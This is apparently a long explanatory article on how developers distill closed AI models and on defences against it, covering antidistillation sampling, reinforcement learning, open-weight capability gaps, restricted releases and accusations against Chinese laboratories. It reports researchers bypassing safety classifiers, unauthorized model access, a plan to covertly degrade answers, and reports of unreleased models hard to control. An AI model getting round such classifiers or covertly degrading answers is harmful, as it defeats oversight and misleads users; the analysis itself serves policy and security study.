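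Zhang and colleagues, whose earlier work Panfilov and colleagues cite, used a somewhat larger student and no reinforcement learning. They collected GPT-5.4 mini's replies to 10,000 prompts and made approximate traces from its answers and summaries. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student scored 76.0% on MATH500 after training on the approximate traces and 68.4% after training on answers alone. The answer-only student did far better than the one in *DistillGuard*, whose MATH score fell by more than half, so how much a student loses without traces depends heavily on the kind of answers and the training.

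None of these students shows that the approximate traces resemble the hidden ones. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) measures that resemblance separately from how well a student learns from the approximations. It compares approximate traces with the visible reasoning of Xiaomi's MiMo, because a closed model provides no original to check against. The paper cautions that a more accurate student doesn't prove that anyone has recovered the teacher's original reasoning. A distiller doesn't need the original, though, if a student learns as well from the approximation.

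Lambert's claim that data without reasoning tokens would be very hard to train on is plausible when the data contains only answers. The experiments with summaries suggest that summaries are a workable alternative to stolen traces, at least for small models, and that hiding the traces mostly adds processing. Javaheri and colleagues consider that this processing takes little compute compared with the reinforcement learning that follows.

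### Altering traces to spoil them for training

A developer can also release reasoning and try to make it useless to a student. Antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this while the teacher is writing. Under this method, the teacher picks token $a$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(a)^{1/T}\,e^{\lambda d(a)}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the teacher's usual probability for the token and $T$ is the temperature. The term $d(a)$ is an estimate, made using a stand-in student, of how much training on that token would harm a student's performance on a chosen task. The developer sets the strength of the effect with $\lambda$.

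Suppose the teacher would write "so" 60% of the time and "thus" 40%, and $d$ is 0 for "so" and 1 for "thus". If $\lambda$ and $T$ are both 1, the teacher writes "thus" 64% of the time. A reader would hardly notice, but many such choices add up over a long trace. With a larger $\lambda$, the teacher also starts choosing tokens that make its reasoning worse.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the method on a Qwen2.5 student with 0.5 billion parameters, using three strengths that cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. The altered traces hurt the student's performance right after imitation. After reinforcement learning, students trained on the two weaker settings had almost caught up with the student trained on normal traces. The strongest setting hurt the student's performance lastingly, but mainly because the teacher had become very bad. The researchers think even a 10% loss would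 be too much for a company to accept in a product.

This is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Averaged over three mathematics tests, the same student scored 40.3% with reinforcement learning alone and 41.6% when ordinary distillation came first. Distillation added only 1.3 points, so even a perfect defence could not have lowered the score much. The experiment does show that a test of a defence has to include the training that follows distillation, and Javaheri and colleagues know of no earlier study that did.

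The same criticism applies to a defence from October 2025. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* proposes rewriting traces so that customers keep the information but students learn less from it. Its experiments compared students with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters after fine-tuning on original and rewritten traces. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defence of this type can last, because text that keeps the information in a trace also lets a distiller produce something similar enough to learn from. Leaving information out would protect the trace better but make the product worse. For example, omitting steps from a proof would hinder distillers, but also researchers who need the whole proof.

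Companies already use some defences that make the data distillers collect less useful, but they describe them only in outline. Google has said its real-time defences can degrade a student model's performance. Anthropic said in September that Claude now summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes stolen transcripts less useful for training, and that it had added further protection for the traces with Claude Fable 5.1.

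The American agencies' advisory goes further, suggesting that providers subtly alter the output they send to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a provider will sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would then receive worse answers and have no way to know.

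## What the student's developer must still supply: reinforcement learning, compute and a large model

Complete, unaltered reasoning traces from the best closed model on sale would give a distiller excellent material for imitation, but a modern reasoning model gets much of its ability from the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. That stage uses the student's own attempts and the developer's own chips, and it works better in a large model. The teacher's API doesn't supply the attempts, the chips or the large model.

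### Why the attempts must be the student's own

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the student's average reward,

$$J=\sum_y q(y)\,R(y)$$

where $y$ is a possible attempt at a problem, $q(y)$ is the probability that the student writes it, and $R(y)$ is the reward, for example 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The student makes some attempts, and training changes its weights in proportion to

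$$\bigl(R(y)-J\bigr)\,\nabla\log q(y)$$

The last factor is the change in the weights that makes attempt $y$ more likely. Attempts that do better than the student's average become more likely, and the others become less likely.

Suppose the student has three ways of solving a kind of problem, and the teacher always uses algebra. The last two columns show how strongly each kind of training pushes the student towards or away from each approach. The numbers can be compared only within a column, because the developer chooses the size of the training steps.

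| Approach | How often the student uses it | How often it works for the student | Push from reinforcement learning | Push from imitating the teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algebra | 10% | 10% | −0.015 | +0.9 |
| Checking small cases | 40% | 60% | +0.140 | −0.4 |
| Half-remembered formula | 50% | 0% | −0.125 | −0.5 |

The student solves 25% of these problems at first. Reinforcement learning trains it to check small cases, which it can do. Imitating the teacher pushes it towards algebra, which it usually gets wrong, so its score could fall to 10%. With enough traces the student might also get better at algebra, but only its own attempts show which approach works for it now.

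In theory, a developer could train the student on the teacher's attempts and correct for the difference between the two models by multiplying each attempt's influence by $q(y)/p(y)$, where $q(y)$ is the student's probability of writing the attempt and $p(y)$ is the teacher's. But a closed API doesn't supply $p(y)$, and the correction fails on long texts. If the student's probability for each token is 0.9 times the teacher's, an attempt of 1,000 tokens gets a weight of about $10^{-46}$. If the developer leaves out the correction and rewards only the teacher's correct attempts, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

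In large training runs, one group of chips generates the student's attempts while another updates its weights, so some attempts come from a slightly older version of the student. Developers have to limit this drift, and another company's model differs from the student much more than an hour-old version of the student does.

### R1-Zero had no teacher

DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on R1 also described R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any examples of reasoning. DeepSeek prompted the model to write out its reasoning and then its answer. The model received a reward if the answer was correct, which a program could check, and another for keeping to the format.

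R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, compared with 79.8% for the finished R1. It did slightly better than R1 on graduate-level science questions (73.3% against 71.5%) and much worse on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench (50.0% against 65.9%). During training its answers grew longer, and it began to stop and recheck its work. But its reasoning was hard to read and often switched between languages. The base model's training data also included answers from OpenAI's models that were on the web, so other models had some influence on R1-Zero.

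DeepSeek began training R1 with a few thousand readable examples of long reasoning, some of them cleaned-up output from R1-Zero. In the supplement to the *Nature* version, DeepSeek reported using about 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and about 41,000 for R1. The two runs differed in other ways, but the figures suggest that good starting examples save a lot of computing time. DeepSeek's use of R1-Zero output also shows that a developer can make its own examples. Microsoft AI later trained its trillion-parameter MAI-Thinking-1 to reason without starting traces, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero.

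A developer with a weak model and no teacher can have the model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the successful attempts, and repeat. This is slow, but it works as long as some attempts succeed.

### Whether distillation matters less as reinforcement learning grows

Lambert thinks distillation's contribution is shrinking. Before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, fine-tuning accounted for much more of what post-training added to a base model, so better fine-tuning data improved the finished model more. Now the first fine-tuning set is only the start of a long process. The developer then generates and filters more data and refines the model with extensive reinforcement learning. Some developers also combine several teacher models through on-policy distillation, which adds more steps between the bought answers and the finished model.

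Others who think distillation is oversold add that a lack of early successes rarely holds reinforcement learning back. Developers struggle more to find enough varied tasks, to write checks that the model can't cheat, and to cope with checks that are sometimes wrong, and bought answers solve none of these problems. A developer that lost access to closed models could also pay human experts to write the starting examples, as American laboratories do through companies such as Scale and Mercor. That would be slower and more expensive, and CNAS describes the Chinese industry that supplies such experts as relatively underdeveloped.

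CNAS argued in June that distillation makes reinforcement learning more productive, because a model that starts out more capable can succeed at harder problems, and a better grader lets it train on tasks that a simple program can't check. The student's developer can then pretrain its next model on the improved model's text, so that the next one starts out more capable still. And because the closed model's developer generates the distillation text on its own chips, the student's developer can use its chips for something else.

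A better start matters more the less often the student already succeeds. At 25,000 tokens per attempt, raising the success rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100 saves almost 250 million tokens per success. A student that already succeeds half the time needs only 50,000 tokens per success, so teaching text can save it very little. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of AIME problems before any reinforcement learning, so a teacher was helpful but not essential there. In research-level physics, reinforcement learning might not be able to start without one.

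Small experiments by Javaheri and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether the benefit of a better start lasts. Imitation before reinforcement learning clearly helped their Llama student, which favors CNAS's argument, but barely helped their smaller Qwen student. Lambert's objection that a frontier model costs too much to use for grading at scale still holds, at least for long tasks.

So distillation can contribute a smaller share of a model's final ability, as Lambert says, and still be very useful whenever a developer moves into a subject new to it.

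### The limit set by compute

In its February 2026 post accusing the Chinese developers, Anthropic argued that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls on chips limit it too. CNAS similarly argues that the controls restrict the computing power available to train better models on the bought text.

Training on the text takes relatively little compute. Even by Lambert's highest estimate of how much the three Chinese developers took from Claude, one pass over all of it would add less than 3% to the tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The base model, reinforcement learning, serving customers and experiments all take more. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu used much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. The chip argument is therefore sound for building a competitive model, but weak for distillation alone.

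In 2025 Anthropic had ten times as much total compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI had even more. Epoch AI doubts that MiniMax and Zhipu can make up the difference by inventing better methods or copying published ones, because the richer laboratories do both as well. A company that learned a rival's method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival would keep improving its models in that time. Epoch AI expects distillation to help the poorer companies more, but not enough to close a tenfold gap.

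However, a gap in compute doesn't produce a proportional gap in ability. Epoch AI lists the training compute of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and its speculative figure for GPT-5 is about eleven times that. On Epoch AI's combined index, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months later, so it benefited from what the field had learned in between, and nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of the reduction in compute came from distillation.

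American companies are now building data centres with millions of chips each, while export controls and weak domestic production limit the supply of chips to Chinese developers. Epoch AI thinks this could widen the gap between American and Chinese AI in the next two or three years, although Chinese companies can rent or smuggle chips. Tang Jie, whom Epoch AI identifies as Zhipu's chief executive, has said that the gap may already be widening.

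### The base model

The student's size limits how much reinforcement learning can improve it, as well as how many facts it can hold. DeepSeek reported that it first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores barely improved, so DeepSeek moved to larger models. The small Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics did improve, but stayed far below R1-Zero.

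*Distilling The Moat* (2026), a blog post on why closed models are hard to protect, points out that the accused Chinese companies need to copy only the abilities that their models lack, because they already have large models. Kimi K3's size is evidence of this. The post also argues that a company needs fewer exchanges as it gets closer to the frontier, citing MiniMax's more than 13 million exchanges and DeepSeek's roughly 150,000. But DeepSeek apparently used Claude for a different purpose, probably grading, so the two numbers don't show how much text each company needed to catch up.

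### How far open-weight models trailed in late 2026

The lag between open-weight and closed models reflects the combined effect of distillation, reinforcement learning, compute and the developers' own research. Four groups have measured it recently. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into an index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran its own tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved.

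| Measure | Date | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Epoch AI, combined index | January–May 2026 | Best available | 4 months |
| CAISI, five subject areas | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, attack on a simulated network | Mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Raschka, benchmark scores | 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
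| Raschka, benchmark scores | 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Two later results from Epoch AI fall near the upper end of this range. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September test on photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, in which open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months.

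Epoch AI's method for the four-month figure favors open-weight models. For each day, Epoch finds the best open-weight model and the most recent leading closed model that was not significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher would raise the lag to six months. The lag averaged three months from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap on this index had not been closing.

The gap may have narrowed since. Mozilla put the index gap at five points on 1 September, down from an average of eight in early 2026. It also estimates that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a long extrapolation, and closed models were still ahead in October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude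 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared the lead.

In AISI's 2026 tests, open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks that tested skills such as finding flaws in software, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. But it only matched the older Opus 4.5 in a simulated attack with 32 steps across a company network, which AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours.

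AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also warns that its result can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps it saw in April 2026 from two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

### How a small benchmark gap can hide a larger one

Developers choose which results to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about level with models released two months earlier. On tests that CAISI chose before seeing any results, some of them not public, it performed like the eight-month-old GPT-5. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants American companies to stay ahead, but it checked that it was running V4 Pro properly by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA, a public benchmark. CAISI (2026) later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release, but still behind the American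 frontier.

The gap also looks small on tests that are too easy for the best models:

| CAISI's test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contest mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Moving programs to another language (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, mostly not public) | 46% | 79% |
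| Difficult hacking challenges (partly estimated for DeepSeek) | 32% | 71% |

CAISI combines such results into a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a test where GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the tasks, the scale predicts that V4 Pro solves 89%. On tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, it predicts 7% for V4 Pro. The difference in ability is the same in both cases, but a user would notice it only on the harder tasks.

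Long tasks also magnify small differences between models. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time looks similar to one that does so 95% of the time on a test of single steps. But on a 50-step job with no chance to correct errors, the first model finishes 36% of the time and the second 8%.

Kimi K3 shows both effects. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, scored it within three points of Claude Fable 5 on its general index. scaling01 notes that Moonshot's benchmark results, taken at face value, suggested that K3 had caught up with closed models released weeks before it. That month, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported a much larger gap on harder work. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, while the leading American models averaged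 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets the attacker run any code on the target, while the best closed models managed it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

On AISI's simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models.

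These tests overstate the advantage of closed models for someone who wants to hack, because the evaluators had switched off safeguards that apply to ordinary customers. The same safeguards make it hard to get hacking answers from closed models, so a distiller would have more trouble copying this skill than contest mathematics. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to treating the gap between open and closed models as a single distance, because that hides which abilities the models have. For much everyday work, the gap may matter very little. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's revenue, whereas hardly anyone used R1 for valuable work. Open-weight models are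 also cheaper. AISI estimated that a run of its network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the cheapest model made the least progress.

Epoch AI thinks its own index may understate the gap, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones. The index also leaves out models without enough public results, and the leading closed laboratories don't always release their best models.

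## Models that a distiller cannot query

A distiller can train only on answers it can get. Only the developer's staff can prompt some models, while others go to a short list of approved customers. A developer can also sell a model to everyone but add safeguards that block answers on certain subjects, so the ability is in the weights but the public can't use it. Anthropic did all three in 2026 with closely related models, and each arrangement gave distillers different access.

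### Claude Mythos Preview

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review of whether the model might damage the company's own systems. In tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and worked out how to exploit them without human help. Anthropic wrote in the system card, its report on the model's testing, that the same skill would help attackers if the model were available to everyone. On 7 April the company announced the model but did not put it on general sale, although its safety policy would have allowed that.

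According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to launch partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that by June the company was adding about 150 more in over 15 countries. Partners could use the model only for defensive security work.

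Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, so the restriction withheld its programming and reasoning abilities as well as its hacking abilities. A distiller outside the programme could buy answers only from Anthropic's weaker Opus models or from competitors such as OpenAI.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) described a handful of people in a private online forum who gained access on the day of the announcement and kept using the model regularly. But a few people's prompts don't produce enough data for a training set. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would cost $1.25 million. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free usage, or about $2 million for each of the first fifty or so partner organisations. Collecting a million such answers through one partner would have used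 more than half of its average share, and somebody would probably have noticed.

### Claude Fable 5

Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a new model of the same class under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the Glasswing partners. Anyone could buy access to Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights but added classifiers. These are smaller AI systems that inspect each exchange and step in when they detect content about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development, or an attempt to distill the model.

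When a classifier flagged a request, Anthropic's apps passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. The API refused the request and gave a reason by default. If the customer had opted to let Opus 4.8 answer instead, the response recorded the switch. The classifiers flagged requests in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

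A distiller could therefore get Fable 5's own answers on most subjects, as long as Anthropic did not detect the distillation. On the blocked subjects it could get only answers from Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, and these were labelled, so it could leave them out of its training data. Fable 5 was modestly better than Opus 4.8 on general tests. According to *Behold Mythos!*, it scored four points higher on Artificial Analysis's index, although Anthropic said that its lead grew as tasks became longer and more complex.

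Anthropic originally planned to let Fable 5 keep answering requests about frontier AI development but make the answers less useful without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt, as Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes. Neither rivals nor honest researchers would have known which answers were worse. Lambert and others objected strongly. Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic switched to openly passing these requests to Opus 4.8, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

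The classifiers also block a lot of information that a distiller could find elsewhere. Anthropic set them to stop many requests that were probably harmless, to leave a margin for error. For a while, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8.

On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and had Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Amazon's method would therefore not have given Moonshot any capability that its own model lacked.

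To copy a blocked ability properly, a distiller would need a way past the classifiers that works across a whole subject and keeps working for thousands of requests. By the end of June, nobody had found one for Fable 5, though Anthropic expected people to find narrower ones.

A distiller might still get part of a blocked ability indirectly. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complex programs can also find the flaws in them. A student model trained on Fable 5's ordinary programming answers would probably get somewhat better at finding flaws too, though nobody has published a measurement of how much.

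Anthropic has since widened access for approved customers. In August, it said that Fable 5 was unsuitable for professional biology research because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, Claude Opus 5. By November, organisations in cybersecurity and the life sciences could apply through separate verification programmes for Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as the public Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

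### Unreleased models in late 2026

The strongest models are probably ones that no customer can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report from 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than any they had released, that these models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

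The sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no scores to show how large the difference is. But the companies have published some of what the models can do. An Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, using an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

In their replies to Axios, neither company disputed that it had such models. OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

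A distiller can train on the published proofs, but a few hundred proofs contain far less text than a typical fine-tuning set, and a finished proof leaves out most of the search that led to it. A less direct route is to distill a public model, which its developer may have trained on text from a stronger private one. This can recover only those abilities of the private model that the public one picked up.

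Some insiders would keep the frontier models inside the companies and sell products built on them for business, science and mathematics. A distiller could buy those products, but it would get only outputs from the tasks each product is designed to do. Other insiders want the companies to stop training stronger models instead, which would give rivals a fixed target to catch up with.

### The distiller's clock starts at release

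A distiller can't begin until the teacher is on sale, and the developer may have been using it for months by then. Anthropic's 2026 dates show this delay.

| Period | Customers with access to Anthropic's strongest announced model | Strongest Claude a distiller could query |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February – 6 April | None | Opus 4.6 |
| 7 April – 8 June | Glasswing partners | Opus 4.6, later 4.7 and 4.8 |
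| 9–12 June | Everyone, except on blocked subjects | Fable 5 |
| 12–30 June | None at first, then some US organisations from 26 June | Opus 4.8 |
| From 1 July | Everyone, except on blocked subjects | Fable 5 |

Anthropic's staff had a model of this class for 105 days before the public did. Suppose a distiller takes three months to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and release a student that matches it. The student is three months behind by release date, but about six and a half months behind if the count starts when Anthropic's staff first used Mythos Preview. Most published estimates of the lag between open-weight and closed models use release dates, so they leave out the time a developer has a model before selling it.

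The distiller can shorten its own part of the delay, for example by adding the new answers in the last weeks of training a nearly finished model, but it cannot shorten the developer's part without stealing the weights.

### When the internal model does research

An internal model may also help its developer build the next one, which would widen the gap over time. In April, Epoch AI called this effect "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years.

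Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic effect is two years of progress in one. It judged that Mythos Preview did not meet this threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. Mythos Preview was better than the previous trend had predicted, but Anthropic attributed the difference to causes other than AI doing research. In June it reported that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones, and that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR, an outside evaluator, reached conclusions consistent with this. By November both models were old, and Mills's sources listed rapid advances in AI research among the abilities of newer ones.

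Suppose a rival starts six months behind, and both companies would progress equally fast without help from AI. If an internal model makes the leader 25% faster, then in a year the leader makes fifteen months of ordinary progress and the rival makes twelve, so the gap grows to nine months. If the model doubles the leader's speed, the gap grows to eighteen months.

Selling the model would pass some of this advantage to rivals, who could train on its answers and use it for their own research. They can do neither if the model stays internal. Anthropic also wants to prevent the research use. It says it has classifiers for frontier AI development because Fable 5 could speed up developers whose models pose similar dangers but who lack comparable safeguards.

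### Whether the setback would be temporary

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected (a different publication from Lambert's Interconnects), visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in spring 2026. He thinks restricted releases would be only a temporary setback for some of them. In his view, Chinese companies distill mainly because they lack good training data. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no parent company whose products could supply it, whereas Xiaomi has data from its devices and ByteDance has its videos. Like CNAS, Xu thinks China's industry for expert-written training examples is underdeveloped. One research team told his group that it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. But Xu considers this a market problem, far easier to solve than building advanced chip-making machines, and he expects suppliers to appear if there is demand.

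Later accusations fit only part of this. Xu wrote that Anthropic had not caught the big technology companies distilling, but in September Anthropic accused Alibaba of it. The accusation suggests that companies with plenty of their own data can still be tempted to distill. It doesn't show that Alibaba depends on distillation as much as the independent companies do, and Xu had allowed that the big companies might distill too.

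Kimi K3 is better evidence for Xu. It was already available on 17 July, when Fable 5 had been on sale for less than three weeks in total, so Moonshot can't have relied on Fable 5's answers for much of its training. K3 still scored close to Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's general index, and about the same as Opus 4.8. Moonshot may have used answers from Opus 4.8 or other public models, as its accusers say, but the restriction on Mythos Preview did not keep K3 far from the frontier on general tests.

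K3 did much worse on hacking, a capability Anthropic had withheld, scoring less than half the leading American models' average on ExploitBench. The restriction may explain this gap, but K3 also tends to fall behind on long, hard tasks in general.

Xu's data suppliers could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic says the most skilled human security experts are still better than Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting flaws, so a Chinese company could hire experts to write examples. The company could not hire anyone to write a proof of the Riemann hypothesis before the model found one. For problems where a computer can check the answer, it could use reinforcement learning instead, but that takes compute, which Chinese companies have much less of.

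Xu is probably right about restrictions like those of 2026, which lasted weeks or months and left strong older models on sale. His argument is weaker for models that developers never release, because he dismisses the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. A company that loses access to a teacher can replace the lost data once and carry on, but if an unreleased model keeps speeding up its developer's work, the company falls further behind every month.

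## How much of the Chinese catch-up came from distillation

Xu expects Chinese developers to replace whatever they stop getting from American models, but whether they can depends on how much they were getting. American companies and agencies have published many figures on how much text the developers took, but almost nothing on how much that text improved their models.

### The February accusations

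In February 2026, three American companies described campaigns to distill their models. According to CNAS, OpenAI wrote of a "maturing ecosystem" whose methods changed as OpenAI added protections. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to extract Gemini's reasoning but did not say who was behind it. Anthropic attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

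Anthropic said the companies targeted the skills that most set Claude apart from other models, namely programming, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude write harmless answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such topics.

Anthropic was highly confident that it had named the right companies. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronized requests and shared payment methods, and request metadata led Anthropic to particular researchers. Other metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and the timing of the requests matched MiniMax's public product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

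That is fairly good evidence of who sent the requests, though only Anthropic can check the logs. Anthropic also wrote that rapid Chinese advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It gave no measurement of this, and the logs can't provide one because they don't show what the developers' models learned from the responses they received.

### Larger counts in June and September

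In June Anthropic told US senators in a letter that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had opened 25,000 fake accounts and, since April, had put nearly 29 million exchanges to Claude through them (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the account by Reuters, which saw the letter. Anthropic also argued in the letter that distillation would help China reach the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview sooner, according to *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba could not buy answers from Mythos Preview, so any such help must have come from weaker Claude models.

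Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers. According to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), it described five campaigns totaling nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of them by Alibaba. 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), an article on a Chinese finance site, attributes two of the other campaigns to Moonshot, with over 23 million exchanges from May to July, and DeepSeek, with over 12.1 million in 14 days of July. DeepSeek's daily average over those 14 days was more than five times the total Anthropic had attributed to it in February. According to news coverage carried by the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd, seven Chinese laboratories have been accused, including Xiaomi, which Xu had listed among the companies with plenty of their own data.

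Some of this traffic served customers directly. Anthropic says that over ten days, Moonshot passed nearly 300,000 requests from its own customers to Claude, mostly to an Opus model, and returned Claude's answers as Kimi's. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026), in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, distinguishes this from distillation because a company that forwards a question uses another model's ability without acquiring it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot also kept at least some of these exchanges for training. If Moonshot forwarded requests at that pace from May to July, they would make up about 2.8 million of its 23 million exchanges. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours.

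If the allegation is true, Claude may have written some of the answers that impressed users of Kimi's online service. Anyone who runs the downloaded weights gets answers from Kimi itself.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese developers reach it through resellers. CNAS describes a large grey market that serves ordinary programmers as well as distillers. Resellers mix a laboratory's requests with unrelated ones, so Anthropic may count some innocent traffic as distillation. Anthropic may also see little of what customers buy through cloud companies such as Amazon, so its counts could be too low. They also exclude anything the same developers took from OpenAI or Google.

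### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the basis of his estimate of 150 to 400 billion for February, gives these figures for each campaign:

| Accused developer | When reported | Exchanges | Tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 |
| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | 34–85 |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | 130–325 |
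| Alibaba | June | 29 million | 290–725 |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | 121–303 |
| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 230–575 |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | 1,510–3,775 |

The two Alibaba rows may overlap, so they should not be added together.

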